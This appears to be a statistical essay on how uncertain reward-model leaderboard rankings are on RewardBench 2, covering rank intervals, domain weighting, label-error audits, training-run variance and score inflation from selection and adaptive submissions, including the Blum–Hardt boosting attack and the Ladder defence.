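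They also show that a test of about 100 questions gives little information about rank. They took 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, an older test, and used results for 15 language models. In 27 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models had rank intervals that reached the top three places. Virology was one of these subjects and had few if any significant differences between models, although the models separated into several groups on clinical knowledge. Ties, with 102 prompts, and instruction following, with 160, are not much larger than these 100-question samples.

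With large datasets, by contrast, even trivial differences become significant. When Neuhof and Benjamini counted every combination of question and prompt wording as a separate observation, each of the 15 models received a single rank, although the models in the middle had very similar accuracies. They warn that this way of counting ignores the dependence between observations and supports conclusions only about that set of combinations. When they tested whether each gap exceeded two points, rather than zero, the rank intervals overlapped again. A user who wouldn't switch reward models for half a point should also test against a minimum gap, chosen before looking at the results.

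### A rough calculation for RewardBench 2

The published RewardBench 2 table gives scores for 21 leading models but not their results on each prompt, so rank intervals require an assumption about how strongly two models' results on the same prompts are correlated. A correlation of 0.5 is plausible, because in Kotawala's 40 pairs of language models, a comparison using separate samples typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. But those models were answering questions, and the results of reward models built from the same base model or trained on the same data may be more strongly correlated.

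The calculation below uses Malik and colleagues' domain scores and prompt counts, and treats the Ties score as a proportion. The first two results are for the top model's lead over LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, which is 2.0 points in the table and 2.05 before rounding. The last column is for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, ranked 9th with a score of 76.5. The coverage level applies to each interval separately, not to all of them jointly.

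| Overlap between models' errors | Standard error of the lead | p-value of the lead | Ranks of top model | Ranks of INF-ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (correlation 0) | 1.5 | 0.17 | 1–2 | 3–21 |
| Correlation 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.06 | 1–2 | 5–19 |
| Greatest possible | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1 | 6–16 |

The lead for first place is significant only if the correlation is above about 0.53, and the published table isn't enough to tell whether it is. Even at a correlation of 0.5, an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of this size would require about 4,000 prompts, more than double the current number. The top model is clearly better than most of the others, though, since it leads every model from 4th place down by at least four points.

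The answer also depends on which average one tests. In pooled accuracy, which counts every prompt equally, the top model leads by 2.1 points. With the same correlation of 0.5, that lead has a standard error of 0.7 and a p-value of about 0.005. The lead in final score is almost the same size but depends more on the small domains. Instruction following, where the top model leads by 19 prompts, contributes 2.0 points to that lead, and the contributions of the other five domains nearly cancel out.

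INF-ORM's position is much less certain. With a correlation of 0.5, only four of the eight models above it are demonstrably better and only two of the twelve below it are demonstrably worse, so its interval covers 15 places. The last row of the table makes the most favourable assumption the scores allow, which is that in each domain the stronger of two models gets right everything the weaker one does. The interval would still cover 11 places. Results for each prompt could therefore narrow it to 11 places at best, or somewhat further if Ties is less noisy than a proportion.

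Simultaneous intervals are even wider. With a correlation of 0.5, the top model could rank anywhere from 1st to 3rd, and INF-ORM from 4th to 21st.

The table ends at 72.5 points, but Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 models. Adding the weaker models to the comparison hardly affects the top model's interval, because Holm's correction tests the clearest wins first and then applies a milder threshold to the close ones. For INF-ORM, however, the first threshold for showing that another model is better rises from 3.0 to about 3.5 standard errors, so its marginal interval starts at 4th place instead of 5th.

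### Bootstrap intervals and tied models

A simpler way to get rank intervals is to resample the prompts many times, rank the models again each time, and take the middle 95% of each model's ranks. The method needs no pairwise tests or corrections, and it preserves the correlations between models. But it fails when models are tied, which is when readers most need to know that the order is arbitrary.

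Neuhof and Benjamini simulated tables of 10 and 30 models with known true scores. Without ties, the bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time, averaged over all settings. With ties, this average fell to 66%. In the settings with a nominal coverage of 95%, coverage with ties ranged from 57% to 77% and was lowest with 30 models. Intervals based on Holm's correction had an average coverage of 98% with ties and more than 99% without, so they were wider than necessary.

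Suppose six models are equally good and one comes first by luck. When its results are resampled, the new scores centre on that lucky score, so the model may fall to second or third but will rarely come last. Its bootstrap interval might then be 1–4, even though any of the six ranks would be equally appropriate. The interval can miss more ranks when more models are tied.

The size of the failure depends partly on the definition of success. Neuhof and Benjamini assign each tied model every rank its group occupies, and its interval must contain all of those ranks. A rule that gave all six models rank 1 would be easier to satisfy for those that happened to come first, but harder for those that came last. Real models are rarely exactly tied, but nearly tied models behave in much the same way on a test too small to separate them.

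Resampling can work if it first removes the observed differences between the models, so that any gaps in the resampled data are due to chance alone. The distribution of these gaps then sets the threshold for the pairwise tests. Unlike Holm's correction, this method accounts for the correlations between the tests, and on large samples it usually gives narrower intervals that are still valid.

Chatbot Arena publishes a range of ranks for each model. Neuhof and Benjamini recalculated these ranges for 45 models with Holm's correction, using about 140,000 comparisons. About half the ranges stayed the same and the rest became wider. Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place, but the model listed 11th, a version of Kimi K2, could be anywhere from 9th to 20th.

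### Tables that people watch as results arrive

The intervals so far assume that evaluators choose the number of prompts in advance and look at the results once. In practice, they often check the standings during a run and stop when the order looks clear. Each check is another opportunity for chance to produce a false difference, and stopping at that point tends to preserve the error.

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) measured this effect by scoring six equally accurate simulated models on 2,000 items and calculating simultaneous 95% rank intervals at 200 evenly spaced looks. At least one interval was wrong in 30% of runs with the exact version of McNemar's test and in 51% with a normal approximation. With a single planned look, the rates were 3.3% and 3.6%, so the tests themselves were sound. When the closest models differed by 0.4 points, the rates with 200 looks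 were 4.6% and 11.7%.

Their alternative, a rank confidence sequence, stays valid however often anyone looks. It is based on imaginary bets. For each ordered pair of models, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets a fixed fraction λ of it on each item, wagering that model A will outscore model B. The money changes by the factor

1 + λ(A's score − B's score)

If λ is 0.5, the gambler's money grows by half when only A is right, halves when only B is right, and otherwise stays the same. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. Eight wins in a row would reach 20 units, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. The 5% limit holds over the whole run, so checking after every item doesn't increase the error rate. The method averages gamblers with five different values of λ, because the best value depends on the gap between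 A and B, which is unknown.

A ranking involves many pairs, so Khosravi and Huo consider every possible order of the models, including orders with ties. Three models have 13 possible orders, and eight have 545,835. For each order, they average the money from all the bets that should fail if that order is true, and discard the order when the average reaches 20. They base the reported rank intervals only on what is true in all the remaining orders. For more than about eight models, they use a faster method that can find slightly fewer differences. In the simulation with six tied models and 200 looks, the exact method made a false statement in 1.6% of runs.

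Tiers are another way to report the same results. A model is in tier 3, for example, if the longest chain of proven differences above it has two models, one better than the other and both better than it. Its true rank must then be 3 or worse. But tier 1 also includes any model with no proven differences from any other model, and a model in tier 1 isn't necessarily better than every model in tier 2.

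Khosravi and Huo tested the method on results for 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, revealing the items in random order. Halfway through MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, the method could establish the order of 50% of the pairs among the twenty highest-scoring models, which formed three tiers on average. Halfway through ARC-Challenge, a science test with 1,172 questions, it could establish the order of almost none. Among all 395 models, where most gaps are large, it could order 86% of the pairs on MMLU and 48% on ARC-Challenge. In 900 runs with smaller selections of models, the method made one false report.

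Letting evaluators look at the results at any time only slightly reduced the method's ability to detect differences. At a planned look halfway through, it found about as many differences among the top twenty as the best ordinary procedure on five of six tests, and four percentage points fewer on the sixth. Early in a run, the ordinary procedures found up to eight percentage points more. Evaluators can also stop testing a model once they know enough about it. Deciding which of the 395 models belonged in the top three on MMLU took 6.2% of the full evaluation.

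By the end of MMLU, the method had established the order of 99% of the top-twenty pairs, but only for scores on those 14,042 questions. Once nearly all the questions have been revealed, the rest can't change the order. Ordinary intervals, which treat the questions as a sample from a larger supply, separated only 55–58% of the same pairs at that point. This lower figure is the relevant one for predicting which model would do better on new questions. The bets can also support claims about new questions, but only if the benchmark's questions are a random sample, and the method then no longer benefits from having fewer questions left to reveal.

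On RewardBench 2, a model normally runs on all 1,865 prompts before its score appears, so repeatedly checking the results is a problem mainly when someone tests an expensive generative judge and stops early. New leaderboard entries add comparisons but no prompts. Kotawala also recommends thresholds that allow for continuous monitoring on public leaderboards. These thresholds roughly double the number of questions needed and leave five of the nine MMLU-Pro pairs unresolved instead of four. Khosravi and Huo's guarantee doesn't cover models added later, because the set of models must be fixed before the results come in. They suggest that a leaderboard could reserve part of its 5% error allowance for future entries, which would widen the intervals for current models.

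## Would the order survive other weights, other labels or another training run?

More prompts of the same kind would narrow the rank intervals on RewardBench 2, but they wouldn't show how much each domain should count, whether the response labelled correct is really the best one, or whether retraining the top model would give the same score. Different domain weights, corrected labels or another training run can each reorder the table even when sampling error is negligible.

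### Counting every prompt equally

The table shows how seven of the 21 leading models on RewardBench 2 rank among all 21 by the usual domain average and by pooled accuracy, which counts every prompt equally. It uses the domain scores from Malik and colleagues and again treats Ties as a proportion.

| Model | Domain-averaged score | Rank | Pooled accuracy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 1 | 88.7 | 1 |
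| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 82.1 | 2 | 86.7 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 5 | 80.4 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7 | 7 | 79.1 | 20 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 9 | 81.3 | 10 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 13 | 82.4 | 7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 16 | 81.8 | 8 |

If each prompt gets equal weight instead of each domain, the first three places stay the same, but Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from 5th to about 14th. Its exact place is uncertain because the models in 9th to 15th place are within 1.3 points of each other. Compared with the small Skywork model in the last row, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 20 points higher in Math, 16 higher in precise instruction following and 13 higher in Ties, but 15.5 lower in Focus and 5 lower in Safety. It leads that model by 4.8 points when domains are weighted equally and trails it by 1.4 when prompts are weighted equally, mainly because Focus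 has almost three times as many prompts as Math.

If domain d has weight w_d, and models A and B score a_d and b_d in it, A ranks above B when

Σ w_d(a_d − b_d) > 0

When model A scores higher than model B in every domain, no choice of non-negative weights can reverse their order. The top model scores higher in every domain than nine of the other 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest Math score of all 21 models and the lowest Focus score, so some weights would put it first and others would put it last.

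Neither weighting is the correct one. The domain average assumes that six skills matter equally, so following an instruction such as a rule about the letter u counts as much as avoiding factual errors. Pooled accuracy weights each domain by the number of prompts that Malik and colleagues managed to build and keep. Focus is probably the largest domain because its responses needed no filtering, which is unrelated to how often users need the skill. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the first RewardBench averages four categories, and within its Reasoning category it weights math items more heavily so that math and code count equally.

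A user who knows what the reward model is for can choose better weights than any of these. A reasonable weight for each domain is the share of the user's prompts in that domain, multiplied by how serious a mistake there would be. The user can then recalculate the table from the published domain scores.

### Predicting a rank in a new domain

The user's domain may not be one of the six. Neuhof and Benjamini have a method for this case too, the rank prediction interval, which is a range meant to contain a model's true rank in a new domain. It starts from the model's rank interval in each of N existing domains, built from pairwise tests, and merges them as follows:

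1. Sort the N best ranks (one from each interval) in increasing order, and do the same with the N worst ranks.
2. Choose an error allowance α for the step from the old domains to the new one.
3. Start the prediction interval at the best rank in position (N + 1)α/2, rounded down, and end it at the worst rank in position (N + 1)(1 − α/2), rounded up.

This works if all the domains, including the new one, are random draws from the same pool. The best rank in the new domain's interval is then equally likely to fall in any of the N + 1 positions among the sorted best ranks of the other N domains. With six domains, there is a 1/7 chance that it lies below all six, and a 1/7 chance that the new worst rank lies above all six. Even the widest interval from six domains may therefore miss with probability 2/7, or 29%. In general, α has to be at least 2/(N + 1).

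The intervals for the individual domains can also be wrong. If each has a 5% error rate, the guarantee for six domains falls to about 66%. Reducing 2/(N + 1) to 5% requires 39 domains, which leaves no allowance for errors in the individual intervals. Splitting a 5% total error rate equally between the two sources of error requires 79 domains.

At the 29% allowance, the prediction interval runs from the best rank in any of the six intervals to the worst. Gemini 2.5 Pro came 1st in Math and 21st in both Safety and Focus, so its interval is 1–21, which excludes no rank. The top model came 1st in two domains but 10th in Ties, so its interval starts at 1st and reaches at least 10th.

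Neuhof and Benjamini's own examples have far more tasks but still only a weak guarantee. For MMLU they merged the intervals of 47 subjects with an α of 50%, which together with the 5% error rate within subjects guarantees only 45% coverage. On ten other subjects, the average coverage for every model was at least that high. They also found two models for tabular data with identical prediction intervals, although one had wide intervals on most datasets and the other had narrow intervals on some and wide ones on others. It therefore helps to publish the intervals for each domain next to the merged one.

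RewardBench 2 does not meet the assumption that domains are drawn at random. Malik and colleagues picked three of its domains to improve on earlier benchmarks and three to test additional skills. Even the 66% guarantee therefore wouldn't apply to a seventh domain, such as translation or legal advice.

### How many labels are wrong?

So far the response labelled correct has counted as the best one. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for labels that are probably wrong in several benchmarks, including both versions of RewardBench and RM-Bench. (Land also co-wrote RewardBench 2.) They had 114 models judge the items and fitted a formula from educational testing to the results. The probability that a model of ability θ agrees with an item's label is

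c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, b is the difficulty of the item, a is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, c is the floor and d is the ceiling. On a sound item, the strongest models nearly always agree with the label, so d is close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. They flagged the item if the second fit was better, which happens when stronger models agree with the label less often than weaker ones do.

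The table shows how the labels in RewardBench 2 were assigned and how many items the audit flagged. The audit left out Ties and covered about four fifths of the prompts in the other domains.

| Domain | Source of the label | Check | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | GPT-4o's judgement of accuracy | Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to choose the same response; spot checks by people | 10% |
| Precise instruction following | A program that tests the constraint | People checked that obeying it hadn't spoiled the response | 21% |
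| Math | Majority vote among model answers | People verified every item | 9% |
| Safety | GPT-4o, with a rubric | People verified every item (Malik and colleagues) or about half (Land and Bikel) | 7% |
| Focus | Wrong responses answer a rewritten prompt | People verified the method only | 10% |

A flagged item is worth rechecking but isn't necessarily mislabelled. To estimate how often the flags were right, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 assess other models' arguments for and against each label. Across all the benchmarks, it classified 81% of flagged items as mislabelled or open to more than one answer, compared with 3% of the rest. But GPT-5.4 may share mistakes with the other strong models, so these classifications aren't fully independent of the flags. The method also fails where strong models agree on a plausible wrong answer. It flagged 4% of the items in GPQA Diamond, a science test whose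 labels experts had checked.

Many of the errors follow from the rules used to build the benchmarks. A program can confirm that one response obeys a constraint even though another serves the user's purpose better, which may be why precise instruction following has the most flags. In RM-Bench, the hardest chat comparisons pair a short correct response with a detailed one that contains a planted error. The audit flagged 32% of them, and Land and Bikel note that the short response can lose more from its brevity than the detailed one loses from its error. Some items have no right answer. Both responses to the RM-Bench prompt "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" refuse to help with domestic violence.

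The number of errors an audit finds also depends on how much agreement it requires. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used models from three providers to examine the 450 most suspicious of 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences. A single model found 191 wrong labels. At least two of the three agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38.

### What random label errors do to a gap

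Suppose each item has two responses, a share e of the labels is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to anything the reward models respond to. A model with true accuracy p scores a point when it is right and the label is right, or when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

For two models A and B, the first e cancels in the difference:

measured gap = (1 − 2e)(p_A − p_B)

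With 10% of labels wrong, a true gap of 2 points shrinks to 1.6. The order stays the same on average but becomes harder to establish. A wrong label changes the result for both models, so they still disagree on as many prompts as before. The number of prompts needed to detect the smaller gap therefore grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the share of wrong labels, or 1.56 in this case. Detecting a true one-point gap between models that disagree on 10% of prompts takes about 12,200 prompts instead of 7,800.

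RewardBench 2 is somewhat less sensitive to wrong labels because it has four responses per prompt. If a wrong label is equally likely to fall on any of the three inferior responses, and a model's mistakes are spread evenly among them, the gap between two models is multiplied by 1 − 4e/3, where e is the label error rate. At an error rate of 10%, a 2-point gap shrinks to about 1.7 points.

Random errors can still change the order of the final scores if they are more common in some domains than in others. If every flag in the table marked a random error, a 10-point gap would shrink to 7.2 points in precise instruction following but only to 9.1 in Safety. The effect is the same as giving precise instruction following a lower weight.

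### Labels that favour some models

Wrong labels do more damage when some reward models share the labeller's mistakes. Let q be the rate at which a model agrees with the wrong labels, and p its accuracy on the items with correct ones. The measured gap is then

(1 − e)(p_A − p_B) + e(q_A − q_B)

The second term can reverse the order, and extra prompts with labels from the same source only make the reversal look more certain.

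In the Chat-Hard category of the first RewardBench, people labelled some items and GPT-4 labelled others. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared NVIDIA's reward model, which was trained on human preferences, with one from Skywork. NVIDIA's model was within 2.2% of Skywork's on the human-labelled items, but 10.8% to 19.2% worse on the GPT-4-labelled ones. Chat-Hard makes up a quarter of the overall score, and the two models' overall scores were only 0.3 points apart (94.1 for NVIDIA's and 93.8 for Skywork's), so the choice of labeller could easily decide which model ranked higher.

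*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), also from NVIDIA, concludes that the GPT-4 labels favour reward models trained on preferences from GPT-4. NVIDIA has an interest in this argument as a competitor, but the contrast between human and GPT-4 labels is hard to explain otherwise. The paper also points out that in some of the benchmark's math items, the correct response puts its answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one puts it after a heading, so a reward model could score well by recognising the format.

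Something similar may have helped the top model on RewardBench 2. Land and Bikel report that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 78% of the flagged labels, compared with 38% for other reward models. If Ties has no errors, the flagged share averages 9.4% over the six domains. A 40-point advantage on those items would add 3.8 points to the final score, nearly twice the model's lead over second place. This estimate is rough because the 78% and 38% come from several benchmarks combined and LMUnit may not behave like the other reward models. Land and Bikel suggest that contamination or tuning towards the benchmark could explain the agreement, but they couldn't test either because Skywork hasn't released the training data.

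Requiring two labellers to agree, as in Factuality, removes errors that only one of them makes, but not errors they share. A model's judgement can also depend on the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgement matched the label on every Factuality item kept in the benchmark, but it scored 73.3% in that domain when Malik and colleagues tested it as a judge with a different prompt.

### Running the training again

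A leaderboard row describes one checkpoint, the set of weights that a particular training run produced, though readers often take it as evidence about a method, meaning a training dataset or a loss function. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, and some of them show how much the details of a run matter. The nine scores below come from the same base model (Tulu 3 8B SFT) and the same preference data. The runs differ only in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the number of epochs, or passes through the data.

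| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

The best and worst of these are 13.7 points apart, more than the 11.6 points between 1st and 21st place among the leading models. A competent developer would avoid the bottom row, but the top two rows still span 6.3 points. A comparison between two datasets therefore means little if one team tuned its settings and the other didn't.

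Scores can differ between training runs even when the settings are the same. Malik and colleagues list two pairs of runs, each pair sharing the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs. One pair scored 60.0 and 59.1, and the other 72.9 and 71.9. The paired runs probably differ in their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training data. Two pairs are too few to estimate the spread well, and some of the gap could come from the limited number of test prompts. But a one-point drop would move INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B from 9th place to a tie for 12th.

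Larger seed studies exist for language models trained on other tasks. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different seeds and found that the variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance. The total variance is therefore about three times the sampling variance, and an error bar that includes both sources is about 1.7 times as wide as one that includes only sampling. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained models with five seeds on two collections of language tasks. On COPA and MultiRC, two of the more variable tasks, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and no seed was consistently the best. Reward models may vary less because they train on far more examples than many of these tasks provide, but the two pairs above are the only direct evidence here.

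Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared several loss functions on the same data and base model. Their scaled version of the Bradley–Terry loss scored 92.7 on the first RewardBench, and the standard version scored 91.5. They report only one score for each. If reruns on that benchmark also differ by about a point, one run of each isn't enough to show that the scaled loss is better.

Repetition makes such claims much stronger. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two preference datasets, separately and combined, starting from five different models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The combined data gave the highest average score all five times, by 1.5 to 8.8 points. Each score is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of several runs, chosen by their results on the benchmark itself. But a result that recurs with every base model is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

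Even a single checkpoint doesn't have one exact score. In Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a developer of the benchmark describes a user who got 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0% from the same reward model by processing one, two or three items at a time. The user had also formatted the conversations incorrectly. With that corrected and some fixes to the code, the scores varied by about one point. The remaining rounding differences are small but can reverse a comparison when two responses have nearly equal scores. The post concludes that an error of 1–3% is unavoidable in most accuracy results. The risk is greatest when two research groups each test their own model on their own setup.

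### Similar scores from different base models

Reward models also inherit strengths from the language model they start from. Malik and colleagues got an average score of 73.3 from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and 72.8 from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct when they trained both on the same combined data.

| Base model | Factuality | Precise instruction following | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
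| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 |

The two models would be neighbours in a ranking by final score, but they are 9 to 11 points apart in four of the six domains. The Llama version leads by 3.1 points in pooled accuracy. The base model can also change the average. When training started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had not been trained to follow instructions, the best result with the same data was only 64.9.

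The order can also depend on which language models wrote the responses. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models gave somewhat higher ranks to answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, than other reward models did. RewardBench 2 uses responses from many language models to limit this advantage, but a benchmark with responses from only one or two model families could produce a different order.

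Benchmark accuracy also misses differences in values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading models from the first RewardBench, all based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every possible one-word answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". Earlier work by some of the same researchers compared two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preferences. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", and the Llama version to "Freedom".

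To isolate the cause, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from small Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference in values between the two narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped shrinking. Training on roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed it, but reward models based on Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones after that many. The difference was also large between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities and may preserve its values too.

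## How much can repeated use of one public test set inflate scores?

A developer who trains ten reward models, runs them all on RewardBench 2 and releases the one with the highest score will usually publish a number that is too high. Every score depends partly on luck, and choosing the highest favours lucky models. If the developer also uses the scores to decide what to train next, the error can grow much faster.

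### The best of k candidates

Suppose k candidates have the same true accuracy, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error s. On average, the highest score exceeds the true accuracy by

s × E_k

where E_k is the expected value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. The standard error of the top model's final score on RewardBench 2 is about 1.1 points (1.08 before rounding). At that level, the best of 10 candidates scores about 1.7 points too high, and the best of 100 about 2.7 points. Since E_k grows only about as fast as √(2 ln k), most of the inflation comes from the first few candidates. The best of 20 would already score 2.0 points too high, which is the gap between first and second place in the 2025 results.

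Variants of one model tend to get the same prompts wrong, and this reduces the inflation. Each candidate's error has a part that all the candidates share and a part of its own. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation ρ, the shared part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance. It moves all k scores up or down together, so selection can exploit only the rest, and the inflation becomes

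s × √(1 − ρ) × E_k

| Candidates | Inflation if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 27 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

It is easy to set ρ too high. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) fine-tuned five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Across all the questions together, the correlation between two variants was typically 0.90. For the plain average of the two test scores, which a leaderboard would use to rank them, it was only 0.46. GSM8K has 9% of the questions but produced 91% of the variance of that average, and the variants agreed much less on GSM8K than on MMLU. RewardBench 2 also averages domains of very different sizes, and its three smallest domains produce most of the sampling variance.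 Two reward models could therefore agree on nearly every Focus and Safety prompt and still differ enough by chance elsewhere that selecting the higher scorer inflates the result. The correlation isn't always lower for the average, though. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated MMLU's subjects, instead of its individual questions, as the random sample.

The formula also assumes that the candidates are equally good, which is the worst case. If their true accuracies vary with standard deviation τ and their errors are independent, the winner's score is inflated by s²/√(s² + τ²) × E_k, and its real advantage over the average candidate is τ²/√(s² + τ²) × E_k. For the best of ten candidates with τ equal to 1.08 points, the inflation and the real advantage are both 1.2 points. With τ equal to 3 points, the real advantage is 4.3 points and the inflation is only 0.6. Selection is therefore most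 misleading among near-copies whose true accuracies are similar but whose scores still differ by chance.

Choosing the highest of many scores also inflates the top result on a leaderboard, even if every developer submits only one model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation by resampling. For SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks, they repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, ranked the models again and measured how far the winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on all 500. They then scaled down the average excess to estimate the inflation on the full test. The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, of which an estimated 0.9 points was inflation. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

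Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the top-ranked model's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The top-ranked model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the adjustment and 0.73 after. Keeping the test set private wouldn't remove this bias, since it comes from sampling error alone.

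### When scores guide the next submission

The inflation grows slowly with k as long as the developer chooses all k models before seeing any scores. Hoeffding's inequality says that a score on n prompts is off by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). For k models the probabilities at most add up:

P(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k·exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right side to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln(40k)/2n). With 1,865 equally weighted prompts, that is 4.7 points for 100 models and 5.9 points for 10,000. These are upper limits, and typical errors are smaller. The hundredfold increase in k adds only 1.2 points because the error is of order √(log k/n).

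This argument fails once earlier scores influence later models. Each score gives some information about the test set, and a model built using that information is no longer independent of the test prompts. In the worst case, the error after k submissions on n prompts is of order √(k/n), so a hundred times as many submissions can produce ten times the error.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrated this with an attack that requires no machine learning at all. The setting is a competition in which n items have hidden yes-or-no labels, and a contestant submits a list of n answers and is told what share of them is wrong. The attack, which they call a boosting attack, has four steps:

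1. Generate k lists of random answers.
2. Submit each list and note its score.
3. Keep the lists that got at least half the answers right.
4. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, used a slightly stronger version, which reverses every answer in a below-average list instead of discarding the list. With 1,865 items, a random list typically scores about one percentage point above or below 50%, so after the reversals the lists average 50.9% accuracy. One such list is nearly worthless, but with 1,000 lists the correct answer to an item gets about 509 votes on average. The vote count varies by about 16 from item to item, so the majority is right on roughly 72% of the items. The same reasoning gives an accuracy of Φ(0.8√(k/n)) for k lists and n items, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

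| Random lists submitted | Score of the best single list | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.8% | 52.3% | 50% |
| 100 | 52.9% | 57.3% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 53.8% | 72.0% | 50% |

In Zheng's simulation on 1,000 items, the score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions, as the formula predicts. Only the final submission depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to inflate the score. In Blum and Hardt's experiment, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels, and the final submission was still no better than guessing on the other 8,000. Rounding the published scores to five decimals, as the competition company Kaggle did, does not prevent the attack. Hiding the score differences that the attack uses would require rounding to about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items.

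An honest developer can inflate a benchmark score in a similar way without noticing. Suppose a team tries 50 small changes to its training data, tests each one on the same benchmark, keeps those that raised the score and combines them. Some of the gains are due to chance, and combining the changes can add these up along with the real gains.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals a score only when it is a clear record. The organiser picks a margin η and treats each submission as follows:

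1. Compute its score on the hidden labels.
2. If that beats the best score so far by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

Most submissions in the boosting attack then reveal almost nothing, because few random lists set a record. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by η only about 1/η times, so the times and values of those few records make up the whole history of feedback. Each possible history leads a given contestant to a fixed series of models. The inequality for models chosen in advance therefore applies again, with the number of possible models in place of k. With a well-chosen margin, the error of the best score shown is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it again depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm. No method can guarantee an error below order √(log k/n).

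This guarantee is weak for a test set of about 2,000 prompts. Ignoring the logarithm and constants, the error bound is the cube root of 1/1,865, or about 8 points, which is several times the gaps that matter on a leaderboard. By the same rough calculation, Zheng estimates that an error of one point would require about a million items. But this is an upper bound, and Zheng found no attack that reaches it, so the Ladder may work better in practice.

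The Ladder gives no protection against someone who opens a new account for every submission, because an account's first score always counts as a new best. Blum and Hardt's version without a fixed margin requires a new submission to beat the previous best by one standard error, calculated from the paired differences between the two. Zheng defeated this version by changing two answers at a time, which makes the differences, and therefore the required gain, very small.

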